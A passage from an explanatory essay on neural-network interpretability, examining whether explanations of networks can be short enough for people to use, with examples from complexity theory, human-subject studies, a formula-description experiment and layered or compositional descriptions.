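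A short description can also be useless. The rules of chess, with an instruction to search every possible continuation, make a short program that plays perfectly given unlimited time, but reading it wouldn't teach anyone why a particular move is good. A short training program and its random starting numbers could reproduce every weight of the network that adds modulo 113, but they wouldn't reveal the waves it uses. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, which Suzuki and Wang list as a limitation of their work. Shortness is necessary for understanding but not sufficient, so a usable explanation may have to be much longer than their minimum.

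### Finding the few inputs that settle a decision

A short explanation may also exist but be very hard to find. One kind of explanation for a single decision is a sufficient reason, a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. In a made-up example, a company scores applicants by adding 5 points for a late payment, 3 for a short address history, 2 for a recent job change and 1 for a prepaid phone, and it refuses anyone with 6 points or more. An applicant with all four items has 11 points and is refused. The late payment and the address history add up to 8, so those two items are enough to guarantee the refusal. No single item reaches 6, so the smallest sufficient reason here has two items.

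For a single weighted sum with a cut-off, like this one, a program can find the smallest set by taking the inputs in order of importance until the decision can no longer change, as Barceló and colleagues prove in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). But according to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), the same work showed that the problem is NP-hard for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

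For neural networks, the problem is in an even harder class. A program has to search for a small set of inputs and, for each candidate set, search for values of the other inputs that would change the decision. These results concern the hardest cases, so finding the smallest set may still be easy for a particular network.

People can make the search less strict by accepting an explanation that usually holds. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) describes a way to measure how often it holds, as the share of possible values for the inputs the explanation leaves out that don't change the decision. In the refusal example, the other three items have eight combinations, and the late payment leads to a refusal in seven of them (87.5%). "Because of the late payment" is half as long as the full sufficient reason.

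The length also depends on what the explanation may contain, so proving that one kind of explanation must be long doesn't show that every kind must be. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when an odd number of its 30 inputs are on. Changing any one input changes the output, so the smallest sufficient reason for every output contains all 30 inputs. But in English, the rule "the number of inputs that are on is odd" takes nine words and covers every output.

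### What counts as short for a reader

People can't keep three million words in mind, but the length of an explanation doesn't determine how hard it is to use. Lage and colleagues study this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), using explanations written as sets of rules. They vary the number of lines and terms, how often the same conditions recur, how many new concepts the reader has to learn, and whether those concepts are named or repeated without a name.

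An earlier paper on the same question, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), gives an example in which "windy" means that an alien is checking the news or coughing. Later rules can use that word. Each use replaces five words with one, so even with the seven-word definition, "windy means checking the news or coughing", the explanation is shorter from the second use onwards. But the reader also has an extra idea to process, so the researchers expected new concepts to increase reading time even though they can shorten the text.

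What people need to do with an explanation matters too. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, treats interpretability as something researchers can't measure directly. They vary the number of inputs a model uses and whether people can see how it works. They then look at whether people can predict the model's output, how closely they follow its advice, and whether they notice its mistakes. An explanation could be short enough for one purpose and too short for another. "Days of the week" is easy to remember as an explanation, but someone who relied on it would wrongly expect OpenAI's weekday neuron to fire for Thursday.

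AI Frontiers quotes Bob Rehder, a New York University professor, who warns that explanations encourage learners to look for general patterns and may cause them to overlook exceptions. This is a particular problem for short explanations, since adding every exception would make them more accurate but also longer.

So the third premise is right that people can take in only a limited amount at once, but this doesn't limit how long the whole explanation can be. A doctor can use a pharmacology handbook without memorising it, as long as she can find the right page and doesn't have to read too much to answer her question.

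### Explaining only the part that matters

Suzuki and Wang still recommend explaining the parts of a network's behaviour that matter for its use, and designing AI regulation on the assumption that explanations will be incomplete. The EU's Court of Justice had already asked for something similar when it required concise explanations of credit scores.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, quote a saying that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". They add that somebody has to choose how to measure precision. An engineer who wants to guarantee a model's safety needs more detail than one who wants to steer its tone. At the highest precision, an explanation would include a lot of noise along with the useful patterns. The formula for the addition network leaves out what seems to be mostly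 noise.

An AI Frontiers article objects that leaving things out of an explanation means losing the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This objection is serious because an explanation that correctly predicts 99.9% of a model's answers is still wrong about 1,000 in every million, and nothing ensures that these are harmless. The article also describes a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. After months of work, researchers found a group of components involved in a task, but these did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

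But a short explanation can also reveal rare cases. Researchers correctly predicted the sparse model's mistakes on long nested lists from a short description of its bracket circuit. The description applied to unusual inputs because it explained a mechanism rather than summarizing typical examples. It is still hard to know which mechanisms to explain. A hospital would probably not have listed the metal tokens on the chest X-rays among the parts that mattered before anyone suspected them.

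### How much text it takes to recover a formula

In *Evolving Explanations*, Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) measured how detailed a description has to be for someone to recover what it describes. They used formulas that a program had fitted to data, because a description of a formula can be checked exactly. A language model, Llama 3 8B, described each formula in words. A second copy received only the description and tried to write the formula. The description passed if the second copy's formula gave values close enough to the original's on 200 test inputs. Otherwise, the first copy wrote a more detailed description.

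The researchers used five levels of detail:

| Level | What the description should include | Runs that had passed by this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overall trend | 4.0% |
| 2 | Each term and the direction of its effect | 57.2% |
| 3 | How large the effects are | 70.4% |
| 4 | Curves and interactions between inputs | 79.6% |
| 5 | A full account of every term | 84.0% |

More than half of the 250 runs needed only the first two levels, while 16% failed even with a full account. The easiest formula multiplied two inputs, and every description of it eventually passed. In the hardest set, whose formulas had 12 to 17 parts, 62% of runs passed. Across all runs, larger formulas tended to need more detail, but the correlation was only 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation.

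These results don't show that short explanations are enough for neural networks, because the largest formula had only 17 parts and no people read the descriptions. It is also puzzling that so many runs passed at the second level, since a description like "The score rises with income and falls with age" doesn't say how much the score rises or falls, and so fits endless formulas. The first copy of Llama presumably included numbers it hadn't been asked for. If so, the levels are a poor measure of the text's length. In four of the five datasets, the level required varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between formulas. So the result often depended more on how well Llama wrote and read the description than on how complicated the formula was.

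The formula for a product of two inputs is shorter than any sentence about it. Words help people who don't read formulas, but they don't necessarily make the explanation shorter.

### Building an explanation in layers

Even if people can take in only a little at once, they can use a long explanation if it lets them read a little at a time. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) suggests that rules and hierarchies can make this possible. An explanation can define a new unit in terms of simpler ones and then use the new unit as if it were simple.

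Suppose somebody sorts the labels of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons into groups of ten, writes a ten-word label for each group, then repeats the process with the groups until fewer than ten are left. This would add only about 11% to the total length. A reader looking for a particular neuron would choose from at most ten labels at each of six levels. She would read no more than 600 words, which takes less than three minutes, instead of spending 205 hours reading every neuron's label.

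This works only if the labels at the top are accurate enough to lead the reader to the right place. Someone who read only the label "Dallas Texas" on a group of Llama's neurons would miss the step from the city to the state. A layered explanation also helps less if distant neurons work together, because the reader then has to follow connections between groups as well as the groups themselves.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a measure of length that includes these connections. They call it compositional description length, and it adds up three costs:

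length = wiring + parts + interpretation

Wiring is the length of the description of how the parts connect. The second term is the length of the description of what each distinct part computes, so a part that the network uses many times counts only once. Interpretation is the length of the description that relates the parts to concepts a person understands.

For example, suppose a block of a network takes 10,000 bits to describe as a single part, but uses the same small part 20 times. If the small part takes 500 bits to describe and the wiring takes 1,000, the new description is 8,500 bits shorter. If the original block had a familiar meaning and the small part is hard to explain, the new description is an improvement only if interpreting it takes no more than 8,500 extra bits. Under this condition, not every compression counts as an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that compressing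 a file doesn't obviously make it easier to understand.

Gauderis and colleagues prove that this length is an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation, and Suzuki and Wang prove a lower limit. Together, the two limits could give a range for how long an explanation of a given network has to be. But nobody has calculated either limit for a language model, and the effort needed to interpret an explanation depends on the reader.

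Dividing a network into parts may also not make it manageable. A computer chip is made of simple parts with a few inputs each, but it has billions of them, so a description of every part would be too long to read. Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that every function a computer can calculate efficiently can be built from such parts without needing an explosive number of them, but that number could still be too large for a readable explanation. Errors can also compound, because their method allows each part's description to be slightly wrong. If each of 50 successive parts makes a number 1% too large, the final number is 64% too large.

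### Concepts that people don't have

All of this assumes that each part means something to a person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a network relies on it but nobody could translate it into human terms. If a network relies on even a few important alien concepts, even a short explanation of it could be impossible to understand. A network that uses only familiar concepts might still need an explanation a million pages long.

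Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that this won't be a serious problem the principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important about how a sufficiently similar intelligence behaves, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory, while its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present both as conjectures, without arguing for either, but they think the weak form has to be true for this kind of research to succeed.

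Even the weak form is hard to test, because a test needs a definition of "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that it could mean most of the variance. But the part of a concept's pattern that Claude could put into words accounted for little of the variance and most of the effect on its answers. An explanation could therefore cover nearly all the variance and miss what most affects the answers, or cover little of the variance and still capture it.

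Gauderis and colleagues use the weak form to explain why compressing a network often makes it more readable. If a network does well by finding real patterns in the world, and people understand the world through the same patterns, removing everything else should leave something familiar. Their theorems don't assume this. They argue that if it is false for some network, a search for simpler parts that people can understand will fail, and that this failure would be informative.

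### Letting a machine read the long version

A person doesn't have to read the whole explanation if a machine can read it for her. Patel and colleagues had a language model rate how interesting their circuit graphs were, and people reviewed only the top ten. Similarly, an engineer could store millions of words about a network and ask a language model whether any of them suggest that the network recognises hospitals.

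The answer would be short but incomplete, and she would have to trust another network to choose what to include. If that network misses something, she can find out only by reading more herself. A more capable network may make fewer errors, but it is usually harder to explain too.

She can still check a specific answer. If the machine's answer is that a group of neurons recognises the metal tokens, she can switch those neurons off, or move a token from one X-ray to another, and see whether the output changes as predicted. This takes minutes and doesn't require her to understand the rest of the network. An answer that the network has no other shortcuts is much harder to check, because no single experiment can show that the machine has found them all.
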